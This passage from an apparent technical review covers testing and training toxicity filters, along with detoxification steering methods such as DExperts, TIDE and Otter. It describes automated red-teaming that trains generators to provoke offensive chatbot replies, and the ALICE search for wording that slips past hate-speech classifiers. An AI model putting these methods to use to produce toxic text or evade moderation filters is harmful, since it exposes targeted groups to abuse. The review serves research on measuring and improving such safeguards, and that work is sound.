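Here $P$ is the ordinary model's probability for the text, $Q$ is the biased generator's, and $d_i$ is 1 if the filter caught the text and 0 if it did not. In the example, each slur or threat gets a weight of 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, and each stereotype gets 0.70/0.20, or 3.5. With 500 harmful texts split 80/20 between the two types, the weighted estimate is 63.5 percent, which is the correct catch rate.

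The correction makes the estimate less precise. The 100 stereotypes now account for 70 percent of the total weight, and the standard error rises from about 1.6 to 3.7 points. Real weights vary far more, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the biased generator makes each of 20 tokens 1.3 times as probable as the ordinary model does, the text's weight is about 1/190. A text that both models find equally probable has a weight of 1, so the result can depend on a handful of such texts.

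Reweighting also can't make up for texts that the biased generator never writes. Nucleus sampling makes this a common problem, since it gives a probability of zero to many tokens that the ordinary model would use. Reweighting doesn't help if the filter will screen messages from people, because nobody knows the probability that users will write a given sentence. It also doesn't correct the labels if the tester has labeled harmless texts as harmful.

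Without valid weights, a test on a biased generator's text can still reveal a filter's weaknesses or compare two filters on the same examples, but it doesn't estimate how much harmful text will get through in ordinary use.

### ToxiGen, a collection written by GPT-3

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write *ToxiGen*, a set of 274,186 statements about 13 groups, including Muslims, women and people with physical disabilities. They wanted to correct existing classifiers' tendency to treat any mention of a minority group as toxic. Classifiers learn this from their training data. In one earlier collection, more than 93 percent of mentions of Jewish people were toxic. A filter trained on such text may block harmless sentences about a group and still miss insults that contain no slurs.

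For each group, ToxiGen has roughly equal numbers of statements meant to be toxic and statements meant to be harmless, with more than 10,000 of each. About 98 percent of the statements contain no word from a list of profanities, so most of the toxicity is implicit, as in stereotypes.

Hartvigsen and colleagues used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as the generator. They prompted it and did not train it on toxic text. They took hostile examples from hate forums and Reddit, and neutral ones from blogs and news articles. GPT-3 wrote similar sentences, and the researchers added the best to their sets of examples. For each final prompt, they listed five sentences chosen at random from one set, and GPT-3 continued the list.

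### How ALICE combines the language model and the filter

GPT-3 wrote most of the statements by ordinary sampling from its most probable tokens. For the other 14,174, Hartvigsen and colleagues used a search called ALICE, which looks for sentences that a filter will misjudge. It is a form of beam search, a procedure that keeps several unfinished sentences at once (ten in this case), extends each by a token and retains those with the highest scores. The score for a possible next token $w_{i+1}$ is

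$$\lambda_L \log P_{\text{LM}}(w_{i+1} \mid w_{0:i}) + \lambda_C \log P_{\text{filter}}(c \mid w_{0:i+1})$$

The first term is higher for tokens the language model assigns a higher probability, which keeps the sentence fluent. The second is higher when the filter assigns a higher probability to $c$, the incorrect label. Both weights, $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_C$, were 0.5.

To look for false alarms, the program starts from harmless examples and favors text that the filter rates as toxic. To look for missed toxicity, it starts from toxic examples and favors text that the filter rates as harmless.

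Suppose a search for false alarms compares two continuations. The language model gives the first a probability of 0.20, and the filter gives it a 0.10 probability of being toxic. For the second, these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.60. With equal weights, the search scores each continuation by the product of its two probabilities, so the second ranks higher (0.06 against 0.02) even though it is less likely under the language model.

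The search for missed toxicity can also turn up harmless sentences. It rewards any sentence that the filter gives a high harmless score, whether the filter missed an insult or the sentence contains none. People therefore have to read the results to count the filter's misses.

### What the human checks found

Hartvigsen and colleagues first compared ordinary sampling with ALICE on the same 125 prompts, about half of them toxic. The filter in ALICE's search was HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language. Human raters judged 68 percent of the statements from toxic prompts to be toxic with ordinary sampling but only 40 percent with ALICE, so the search had often led GPT-3 to write something harmless. Even so, HateBERT misjudged 33 of all the ALICE statements (26.4 percent), compared with 21 of the others (16.8 percent).

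A larger check covered 8,960 statements, about half from each method:

| | Ordinary sampling | ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| Statements from toxic prompts that raters judged toxic | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| Statements from harmless prompts that raters judged harmless | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Toxic statements that HateBERT missed | 26.9% | 59.0% |
| Harmless statements that HateBERT flagged | 11.4% | 15.5% |

This time the ALICE statements from toxic prompts were toxic more often than the others. The two methods did not use matching prompts here, so the smaller check is better evidence of how the search affects toxicity. The larger one gives better estimates of how often HateBERT fails on each kind of text. HateBERT missed more than twice as much toxic text when ALICE had chosen the wording, although the language model and the 13 groups were the same. Neither figure measures how often HateBERT misses toxic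 text that people write online.

The first row of the table also shows why a test can't take its labels from the prompts. With ordinary sampling, raters judged only 58 percent of the statements from toxic prompts to be toxic. If a test labeled every such statement toxic, a filter that always agreed with the raters would appear to miss the other 42 percent.

For the final test set, three people rated each of 792 statements. About 90 percent of the statements seemed human-written to most of their raters, so most were at least realistic. All three raters agreed on whether a statement was toxic in only 55 percent of cases. Raters can also miss hostility that depends on outside knowledge. They judged a message thanking "MGTOW" to be harmless, probably because they did not recognize it as the name of a misogynistic movement.

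### Training filters on the generated text

Hartvigsen and colleagues then trained HateBERT and a second classifier, ToxDectRoBERTa, on ToxiGen and tested them on unseen text. Each score in the table is the probability that the classifier rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Test collection | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | ToxDectRoBERTa before | ToxDectRoBERTa after |
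|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen test set | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

People wrote the texts in the first three collections, and both classifiers improved on all of them, by 0.05 to 0.19. This is good evidence that machine-written examples can teach a filter something about human-written insults, even when many of the training labels are wrong. But the gains on ToxiGen's own test set were larger, at 0.36 and 0.39, so much of what the classifiers learned was probably specific to the way GPT-3 writes or to the examples in its prompts.

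HateBERT also scored higher on statements generated by the same method as its training data. After training only on ALICE statements, it scored 1.00 on the ALICE part of the test set and 0.80 on the rest. After training only on the other statements, it scored 0.95 on the rest and 0.80 on the ALICE part. A developer who retrains a filter on one generator's output therefore needs to test it on text from a different source to find out whether it has improved in general.

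### Writing questions that draw offensive replies

In *ToxiGen*, the generator's text goes straight to the filter. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a generator to test a chatbot. One model writes a question, the chatbot answers it, and a filter classifies the answer as offensive or not. The chatbot was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, prompted to act as an assistant. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a version with 1.4 billion weights served as the filter.

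The researchers began with a neutral prompt, "List of questions to ask someone", and collected 500,000 questions. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7 percent, as offensive. They then biased the generator toward questions like those that had drawn the flagged replies, first by putting some of them in the prompt and then by training on them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the generator more for a question when the classifier was more confident that the reply was offensive. They also penalized the generator for moving too far from its earlier predictions.

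The table compares these methods with questions written by people paid to provoke chatbots. The last column measures variety as the share of three-word sequences that were unique.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Prompt with successful questions | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Training on successful questions | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
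| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

Most of the generated questions were not offensive themselves, but the generator had learned to provoke bad replies. Human testers relied more on offensive questions, and the two approaches found partly different problems. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human testers' dialogues. Gopher's developers could also trace some of the replies to its training text, which contained one joke about dyslexia 546 times. They could then remove the joke before training another version.

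With the weakest penalty, the generator drew offensive replies more than 40 percent of the time, but 78 percent of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often worked. Such a test mostly measures one weakness. The standard-error formula also assumes independent test cases, so 500 versions of the same question give a much less reliable estimate than 500 different ones.

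*No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) found the same trade-off with much smaller models, using GPT-2 Large to question BlenderBot, an open chatbot. The share of offensive replies rose from 1.67 percent with a neutral prompt to 68.91 percent after reinforcement learning, but 83 percent of the questions then contained the same sexual word.

### The classifier that learned who speaks first

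Perez and colleagues also used their classifier to measure how offensive the generated questions were. It flagged questions 3.5 times as often as the chatbot's replies because it had learned to treat a remark's position in the dialogue as a sign that it was offensive. In every training dialogue, a person trying to provoke a chatbot spoke first, so the odd-numbered turns were the person's, and these were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the chatbot's turns.

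They fixed this by putting "Hello" in front of each question before classifying it, which moved the question to the second turn. The share of questions flagged then fell by a factor of 3.5. An ordinary accuracy test on dialogues from the same collection probably would not have revealed the flaw, because a person speaks first in those too and the shortcut gives the right answer more often than not.

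The results for the chatbot's replies depend on the same classifier. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of the harmless replies to the 500,000 neutral questions, about half of the 18,444 flagged replies would be false alarms. Offensive replies that the classifier missed would not appear in the count. Reinforcement learning could make the false alarms worse, because the generator is rewarded when a reply is flagged, even if the flag is wrong. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold to reduce misses, and having people or other classifiers check the flagged replies.

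### Tests of other filters since 2025

*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight hate-speech detectors on 7,838 texts that six language models wrote about 34 groups. At least two people labeled each text, so the results don't depend on what the prompts asked for. The main measure was the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls when a detector misses hateful texts or raises false alarms. The best detector, TweetHate, scored 0.864 overall. Perspective scored 0.821 overall, but only 0.621 on text from GPT-4, compared with 0.878 on text from the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation service also did poorly on GPT-4's text, scoring 0.658.

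The F1 score depends on the share of texts that are hateful, which was 72 percent for GPT-3.5 and 31 percent for GPT-4. But that share can't explain why Perspective wrongly flagged about 54 percent of GPT-4's harmless texts, up from about 19 percent for GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues point to swearing, which appeared in 53 percent of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17 percent of GPT-3.5's. Both models are now old, but the result shows that a detector's score on one generator may not hold for that generator's successor.

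*HateBench* used prompts alone to steer its generators. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained theirs to write harmful replies, which makes those generators deliberately biased models in the full sense. The researchers defined four levels of severity for 11 topics, from general discussion of something harmful to practical help with it. They trained separate generators for the four levels, each on a few hundred human-checked replies. Experts then checked and labeled every reply in a test set of 988 examples.

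Existing filters did worse on the milder replies. A filter's confidence that a reply was unsafe was only weakly related to how severe the reply was, so a platform can't block only the worst replies by raising the confidence threshold. Yin and colleagues also trained a filter on text from the same kind of generators, and it beat the best public filter by 4.3 percent. Its lead on their own test set could partly come from training on such text, but it also did better on seven public collections.

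In Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, the generator learns from the filter's mistakes, and the filter then learns from the generator's text. They describe this as a game:

$$\min_{\text{filter}}\;\max_{\text{generator}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_{\text{filter}}(y \mid \tilde{x})\right] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a generated text and $y$ is its correct label. The generator is trained to lower the probability that the filter assigns to $y$, and the filter is trained to raise it. The last term penalizes the generator for moving away from its original predictions, like the penalty that Perez and colleagues used.

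Deng and colleagues prove that the generator and the filter settle into an equilibrium in which neither can do better by changing alone. The proof assumes that each can choose any probability distribution, which real networks cannot do. It also assumes that an example's label stays correct when the generator rewrites it in another language. If an insult becomes harmless when rewritten, the filter's correct answer counts as a mistake. ALICE has the same problem. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, a filter with half a billion weights did more than 20 percent better on average than others of similar size, and about 10 percent better than larger ones.

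None of these studies tests a filter by running it in the decoding loop of a model trained on toxic text. ALICE uses the filter at every token, but it only prompts its generator and doesn't train it on such text. The generators in *BingoGuard* learned from harmful text, but filters judge only their complete replies. Deng and colleagues use the filter's mistakes to train the generator, not to choose its next token. Surana and colleagues mention earlier work that used reinforcement learning to train models to write implicit toxicity that standard classifiers missed, so the classifier influenced training there too.

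### Near misses and swapped groups

Testing a filter only on harmful text doesn't measure false alarms, and randomly chosen harmless text is often too easy to classify. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) addresses this by having 74 open models write pairs of similar examples, one risky and one harmless. The pairs are used to train a filter, but the same design would suit a test, because a filter that reacts only to the subject or to alarming words will misclassify one example in each pair.

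Generated examples also need to resemble what a filter will encounter. In *Fence* (2026), a second model classifies examples as real or generated and outputs an explanation, which a third model uses to improve the generator's prompt. The second model checks only whether an example looks real, not whether it breaks the filter's rules, so a realistic example can still have the wrong label.

Even a filter with a high overall score may fail more often for one group than for others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four current language models as hate-speech classifiers on HateCheck, a set of test sentences built from templates. The models' average accuracy across hateful and harmless sentences was between 95 and 97 percent. But one model, Hy4, missed hateful sentences 8.3 percentage points more often when they targeted women than when the same sentences targeted another group.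 The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. Hy4's misses included openly hostile sentences such as "Women are just so sickening."

A general test could easily miss a gap of that size. If a tester divides 500 harmful texts among 13 groups, each group has about 38. At a detection rate of 90 percent, the standard error is about 4.9 points for each group and 6.9 points for the difference between two groups. Using the same sentences for every group reduces the error, because no group gets harder sentences than another. A generator can also write many more examples for each group, but people still have to check the labels.

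## What do these steering methods miss, and what do they cost?

A filter that overlooks stereotypes also distorts research on steering, because researchers use the same kind of filter to score steered text. A method can appear successful by removing only what the filter detects. Surana and colleagues looked for this weakness in their 2026 replication of DExperts by testing the method on two kinds of prompts.

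In one test, GPT-2 Small was steered with the small expert and anti-expert that Liu and colleagues published, and one text per prompt was scored with Perspective. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, 4.2 percent of the unsteered texts scored 0.5 or more, and none of the steered texts did. On prompts from ToxiGen, whose statements about minority groups rarely contain slurs, 1.5 percent of the steered texts still scored 0.5 or more. Steering raised the average time per text from about 0.2 to 2.0 seconds.

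Surana and colleagues' measurements support only a weaker version of each of their three conclusions about DExperts: that it eliminates explicit toxicity, is brittle against implicit toxicity, and makes generation about ten times slower.

### How 4 percent of texts can mean half of all prompts

The 4.2 percent seems to conflict with the 52 percent that Liu and colleagues reported for unsteered GPT-2 Large in 2021. But the older figure is the share of prompts with at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, while Surana and colleagues generated a single text per prompt. If every attempt on every prompt had the same independent risk of 4.2 percent, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 would be

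$$1-(1-0.042)^{25}\approx 0.66$$

Differences between prompts probably explain why the measured figure is lower. If half the prompts had a risk of 8 percent per text and the other half 0.4 percent, the average would still be 4.2 percent. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts would be 88 percent for the risky prompts and 10 percent for the others, or 49 percent overall. The two studies also used models of different sizes and versions of Perspective from different years, so the figures are compatible.

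The result of zero for steered text is harder to interpret, because Surana and colleagues do not say how many prompts they used. When the same small pair of models steered GPT-2 Large in 2021, the toxicity probability was 0.118, which implies that at least 0.5 percent of single texts were toxic. At that rate, the chance of finding no toxic text would be 37 percent in a sample of 200 texts and less than 1 percent in a sample of 1,000. The replication confirms that DExperts makes toxic text rare on these prompts, but does not show that the method eliminates it.

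A repetition penalty may account for part of the reduction. Surana and colleagues lowered the steering strength from 2 to 1.5 because the text was repetitive, and added the penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. They list it only for the steered runs, so the unsteered runs may not have used it.

### The missing baseline for ToxiGen

Surana and colleagues do not report how often unsteered GPT-2 Small writes toxic text after the same ToxiGen prompts, so they have not shown that DExperts works less well against implicit toxicity. Steering removed nine-tenths of the toxicity if the unsteered rate was 15 percent, but none if it was 1.5 percent. The steered texts in this test could also run to 30 tokens instead of 20, which left more room for toxic content.

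Even the 1.5 percent figure is uncertain because Perspective makes errors. The true share could be higher if Perspective missed veiled insults, or lower if it flagged harmless mentions of minority groups.

Surana and colleagues read the failures and found stereotypes presented as facts, coded language, and compliments that imply an insult. They blame the anti-expert's training data, which consists mostly of openly toxic comments. This is plausible, but tests of MaRCo, the rewriting program, are evidence against it. MaRCo's anti-expert also learned from openly toxic comments, yet human raters preferred MaRCo's rewrites most clearly on subtle remarks.

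### Insults of a kind the toxic model has not seen

A better way to test generalization is to leave one kind of toxicity out of the biased model's training and measure that kind separately. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detoxification for LLM*. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to be toxic, using hateful sentences about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion from the collection behind MaRCo's DynaHate test. They then used ToxiGen prompts to test for toxicity about those subjects and about physical and mental disability, which they had left out of training.

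Their toxic model does not steer the final model directly. It steers a larger Qwen2.5 model, with 3 billion weights, while that model rewrites hateful sentences in milder words. Shao and colleagues then train the final model, such as GPT-2 XL, on 640 of the rewritten texts. The rewriting works like this:

- For each token, the program measures the distance δ between the two models' probabilities and converts it into a steering strength between 0 and 1, $\alpha = \ln(1+\delta)/(1+\ln(1+\delta))$.
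- It selects the tokens that the toxic model favors most relative to the rewriting model. The larger α is, the more tokens it selects, up to half the vocabulary.
- It lowers the rewriting model's logit for each selected token by α times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit.
- It produces 18 versions of each sentence and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original. Detoxify, the open classifier, supplies the toxicity score.

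The third step is flawed because the strength of the steering depends partly on an arbitrary feature of the toxic model, the overall level of its logits. Adding the same amount to all of them leaves the model's predictions unchanged but changes the penalty. In the three-token example used for DExperts, with δ measured as total variation distance (one of five measures that Shao and colleagues tried), α is 0.16 and the probability of "her" falls from 0.42 to 0.35. If all the toxic model's logits were 10 higher, the probability of "her" would fall to 0.10, although the toxic model itself would still assign "her" the same probability as before.

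The table shows the toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts, again based on 25 continuations per prompt but scored by Detoxify. The first number in each cell is for the four subjects in the training data, and the second is for disability. UniDetox, the strongest earlier method for every model except Falcon, trains the final model on synthetic text.

| Final model | Untreated | DExperts | UniDetox | Trained on rewritten text |
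|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 / 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.42 / 0.25 | 0.18 / 0.19 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.36 | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.18 |
| OPT, 6.7B | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.16 / 0.19 |
| Falcon, 7B | 0.59 / 0.56 | 0.29 / 0.25 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.13 / 0.15 |

In *Detoxification for LLM*, GPT-2 XL scored 0.54 untreated and 0.18 after treatment. The paper's summary describes the result as a fall from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of the best rival methods.

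DExperts reduced toxicity about disability by 10 percent for GPT-2 XL and 35 percent for Llama 2, compared with 11 and 24 percent for toxicity about the other subjects. Shao and colleagues do not say what they trained the DExperts anti-expert on. It may have seen insults about disability, in which case these results would not show that DExperts generalizes to new subjects.

The evidence is clearer for their own method, because they also tested rewriting the sentences without the toxic model. With only an instruction to rewrite, GPT-2 XL scored 0.48 on the familiar subjects and 0.38 on disability. Adding the toxic model cut these scores by 46 percent, to 0.26, and by 24 percent, to 0.29. So the toxic model helped about half as much with disability, the kind of insult it had not seen.

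The three larger final models do not show this weakness. For Falcon, adding the toxic model lowered the score from 0.18 to 0.13 on the familiar subjects and from 0.25 to 0.15 on disability. For Llama 2, ordinary contrastive decoding did better than the new rule, scoring 0.15 and 0.16, and produced more fluent text. The results suggest that a toxic model can help with unfamiliar targets, but how much varies between models. Disability is also only one category, and its insults probably share much of their wording with insults in the other categories.

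When Shao and colleagues used a rewriting model with 7 billion weights instead of 3 billion, the small toxic model made almost no difference. The larger model could apparently follow the instruction to write mildly without help.

### What the lower scores leave out

The models trained on rewritten text also produced much less varied text. For GPT-2 XL, the measure of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.46 to 0.22. This loss of variety probably lowers the toxicity probability by itself, because 25 identical continuations of a prompt would give the model only one chance to write something toxic. Reporting the share of individual texts that are toxic would separate this effect from a real reduction in risk.

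Detoxify also selected the rewritten sentences and later scored the models trained on them. A rewrite that contains an insult Detoxify doesn't detect therefore does well at both stages. In one published example, the original sentence uses a slur to claim that Jewish people are in charge. The rewrite, "the Jews have taken control", removes the slur but keeps the conspiracy theory, so the training text now contains implicit instead of explicit toxicity.

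Shao and colleagues relied mainly on automatic measures and acknowledge that they did no systematic human evaluation. Human raters could check whether the new models express fewer prejudices or the same ones more politely.

### When dialect and group names count as toxic

Errors in labeling minority speech can teach the anti-expert to favor a dialect's ordinary words, which steering then makes less likely. Suppose a word from African American English is twice as probable under the anti-expert as under the expert. With α set to 2, the DExperts formula multiplies the word's probability by one quarter before rescaling.

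Automatic evaluation can hide this loss of harmless speech. If the classifier that scores the output also labels the dialect toxic, a system that avoids the dialect gets a better toxicity score. Its perplexity may improve too, because a reference model trained mostly on standard English assigns dialect a lower probability.

Names of groups can cause the same problem. If most training comments that mention gay people are hostile, steering can make the word "gay" less likely, even in a sentence about a wedding.

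Xu, Pathak and colleagues showed in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) that early detoxification methods, including GeDi, made language models worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. They traced the failures to accidental correlations in the toxicity data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues found that detoxified models did worse on text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. They also found that human raters often disagreed with high toxicity scores for text from strongly detoxified models, so the few texts that a classifier still flags after steering may include many false alarms.

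Shao and colleagues' 2026 results illustrate this problem, though they did not set out to study it. To measure toxic vocabulary, they listed the 50 words that a standard formula scored as most characteristic of their hateful sentences. The list contains slurs and swear words, but also "black", "gay", "jews", "white", "love" and "good". They report that GPT-2 XL used the listed words 40 percent less often after training. They count this as an improvement, but a model that had only stopped mentioning gay people would also improve on this measure.

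Two of the five rewrites that Shao and colleagues published delete the mention of the group. One changes "noisy black chicks" to "noisy chicks", and another removes the word "moslem" from a threat against a family. A model trained on many such rewrites could learn to avoid mentioning the group at all, even though deleting the word may be reasonable in a hateful sentence. Shao and colleagues also say that rewriting removed many nonstandard spellings. Some of these were disguised insults, but writers also use nonstandard spelling to represent dialect.

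Surana and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective wrongly flags African American English, but neither they nor Shao and colleagues measured how their methods affect the dialect. They could measure how well a model predicts harmless text in the dialect, and standard English text on the same subjects, before and after steering. If prediction gets worse only for the dialect, the method is suppressing the dialect as well as toxicity.

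### Why three models need not be ten times slower

Surana and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small with two other models of the same size, so each token required running three equally large models. This explains a threefold slowdown, but not a tenfold one. *Predicting Rewards Alongside Tokens* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured DExperts on GPT-2 Large with an expert and anti-expert of the same size. Generation took 2.97 times as long as ordinary generation and used 3.05 times the memory. With only an anti-expert, time and memory both roughly doubled.

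Combining the logits adds little time because it takes far less computation than running a network. The rest of the tenfold slowdown probably comes from the program or the hardware. For example, the three models strained the graphics processor's memory, and the steering program may not have stored the results for earlier tokens, a common optimization that avoids computing them again.

Surana and colleagues also found that the average time rose from 2.0 seconds on ordinary prompts to 3.2 seconds on ToxiGen prompts. DExperts does no searching and runs the same three models once per token, whatever the text. That doesn't fit their suggestion that it works harder on difficult prompts to find a safe continuation.

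Text length is a simpler explanation. The ToxiGen texts could have 30 tokens instead of 20, so at the same speed per token, generation would take 3.0 seconds instead of 2.0. Longer prompts could account for the remaining 0.2 seconds, since the prompts used to build ToxiGen were lists of several sentences, while those in RealToxicityPrompts average about twelve tokens.

A developer can also avoid most of the added memory and computation by using smaller steering models. Two copies of GPT-2 Small add 32 percent to the number of weights in GPT-2 Large, and in 2021 experiments the small pair reduced toxicity slightly more than the large pair did, with some loss of fluency. For a base model with 70 billion weights, two 7-billion-weight models would add 20 percent. Running the three models at the same time on separate processors can shorten the delay further, but does not reduce the total computation.

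### Putting the toxic voice inside the base model

Yuan and colleagues reduced the extra computation further with a method called Otter, which adds new weights to every layer of the base model and trains only those. Blocks of zeros in the enlarged weight matrices let the new parts use the base model's internal values without changing them. A single run therefore produces the base model's usual logits along with the predictions that would otherwise come from a separate expert and anti-expert.

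The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large. Time and memory are multiples of the unsteered model's.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.520 | 25.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 | 1.98 | 2.02 |
| Otter, anti-expert only | 0.167 | 56.7 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| DExperts, both models | 0.128 | 32.4 | 2.97 | 3.05 |
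| Otter, both | 0.119 | 38.6 | 1.03 | 1.27 |

Otter saves a lot of time but moderately reduces fluency. Its 0.009 lead over DExperts in toxicity probability means little, because the DExperts scores match those published in 2021, and the Perspective toxicity scorer has changed since then.

The memory figure is also somewhat uncertain. The enlarged model has 1.24 billion weights, 60 percent more than GPT-2 Large's 774 million, but its reported memory use is only 27 percent higher. Even a 60 percent increase would be much less than the 205 percent that DExperts needs.

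Yuan and colleagues also tested whether Otter needs its new weights inside the network. When they trained only an extra output layer on top of GPT-2 Large, the toxicity probability was 0.252, about twice Otter's. The base model's final hidden states evidently do not contain all the information needed to reproduce the predictions of toxic and non-toxic models.

Shao and colleagues' method needs no extra computation during text generation, since the final model runs by itself after training. Before that, however, it requires training the toxic model and generating 18 versions of every sentence. They propose the method for cleaning pretraining collections, but they tested it on models that had already learned from uncleaned web text. Rewriting an entire pretraining collection 18 times would be far more work than preparing 640 texts.

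### Steering without a toxic model

The strongest case against building an anti-expert is that other methods may do the same job. One is TIDE, which Saglam and Kalogerias introduced in the February 2026 study that also reran DExperts. TIDE adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt, guided only by a toxicity classifier, and leaves the model's weights and the rule for choosing tokens unchanged.

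The program first generates a continuation and scores it. It then adds small random changes to the prompt's vectors, generates new continuations and sees how the score changes. It estimates the direction in which toxicity rises as

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

$X$ stands for the prompt's vectors, $\Phi$ for the toxicity score of the continuation, $U_i$ for a random change and $\mu$ for its size. If a change raises the score from 0.60 to 0.65, it shifts $g$ toward that change, so the program moves the vectors the opposite way. It then scores a new continuation and repeats the process until the score is below 0.5 or it has completed ten rounds. The changes are so small that each vector is still closest to its original token, so the prompt reads the same to a person.

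The table shows results for GPT-2 Large on the 1,199 difficult prompts, with three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1. RAD uses a reward model, which scores possible continuations for toxicity but does not write toxic text. DeStein and Toxification Reversal shift the base model's internal vectors away from a toxic direction.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
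|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 63.9% | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 56.2% | 4.2 |
| Toxification Reversal | 32.1% | 6.6 |
| GeDi | 25.0% | 7.5 |
| RAD, moderate strength | 12.0% | 5.5 |
| DeStein | 6.2% | 8.7 |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 5.5 |

TIDE keeps searching until Perspective scores a text below 0.5, and Perspective also supplies the final score, so TIDE's 0.3 percent is less impressive than it looks. When Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the texts with Detoxify, most of TIDE's advantage over RAD disappeared. The average maximum toxicity was 0.114 for TIDE and 0.121 for RAD, compared with 0.156 and 0.209 under Perspective. TIDE did keep a clear lead on Qwen3, a newer model.

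RAD is therefore the stronger alternative to using a toxic model. It reduced toxicity far more than DExperts at this low temperature, and its text was more fluent than GeDi's. But the comparison is unfair to DExperts, because its steering has little effect at such a low temperature. Saglam and Kalogerias also ran a test at a temperature of 1, with 25 continuations per prompt, but left out DExperts. RAD lowered the toxicity probability for GPT-2 Large from 99 to 23 percent at its strongest setting, but only from 64 to 49 percent for Qwen3.

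TIDE takes longer to run than either. On GPT-2 Large, it needed about three rounds of nine texts per prompt and took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 for RAD. On Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 9.0 seconds, compared with 1.0 for RAD. Half the Llama prompts took less than 3.3 seconds, but a few very toxic ones needed many rounds. The classifier must also score every text, and the free version of Perspective that Surana and colleagues used allowed only one request per second. At that rate, scoring alone would take nearly half a minute per prompt.

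The extra computation these methods need may be hard to justify for harmless prompts. On BOLD, a collection of openings from ordinary text, unsteered Llama 3.1 produced a toxic continuation for only 0.3 percent of the prompts, and Qwen3 for almost none. TIDE needed only one round for nearly all of these prompts, but with Llama 3.1 one round means generating and scoring 17 texts. DExperts runs its extra models for every token, even when the text is harmless.

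*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for toxicity inside the network instead. A language model contains many attention heads, small units that combine information from different parts of a text. *CausalDetox* selects the heads whose output best accounts for whether a text is toxic, after allowing for shared features such as topic and style. While the model writes, it shifts those heads' output by the difference between their average output on harmless and toxic versions of the same sentences.

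In one version, the program calculates a separate shift for each prompt from the most similar examples. This could help with insults that take different forms for different groups. Wang and colleagues report that it reduced toxicity by up to 5.34 percent more than the methods they compared it with, but that is their best result, not the average.

These alternatives all depend on toxic data. RAD needs labeled examples to train its reward model, and CausalDetox needs toxic sentences paired with harmless versions. TIDE requires no new training, but building its classifier required toxic examples. Errors in labeling text written in dialect can affect all three.

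### Which models a developer can steer

Most of this evidence comes from models that only continue a text. Surana and colleagues used GPT-2 Small. Shao and colleagues, like Saglam and Kalogerias, tested toxicity on models that had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Yuan and colleagues tested toxicity on GPT-2 Large and used Vicuna, a chat model, only to test faster generation.

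The results for instruction-trained models come from methods other than the original DExperts. Zhang and colleagues' opposed prompts helped mainly where safety training was weak, and Dong and colleagues' contrast between layers improved Llama 2 Chat only slightly, as judged by GPT-4o. So it is unclear how much a toxic anti-expert would help a current model with thorough safety training.

DExperts is also limited when a service returns probabilities for only the top few tokens, as OpenAI's did for GPT-3 Ada, because it cannot then choose any other token. This matters little when those tokens cover most of the probability, but it can make open-ended writing less varied.

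Even when a service provides enough probabilities, steering from outside is slow and takes more computation. The program has to choose each token itself and send the growing text back for the next one. A 200-token reply to a 100-token prompt therefore takes 200 requests containing about 40,000 tokens in total, compared with one request containing 100 tokens in ordinary use. The service can reduce the computation by storing earlier results, but the delay from 200 separate requests remains.

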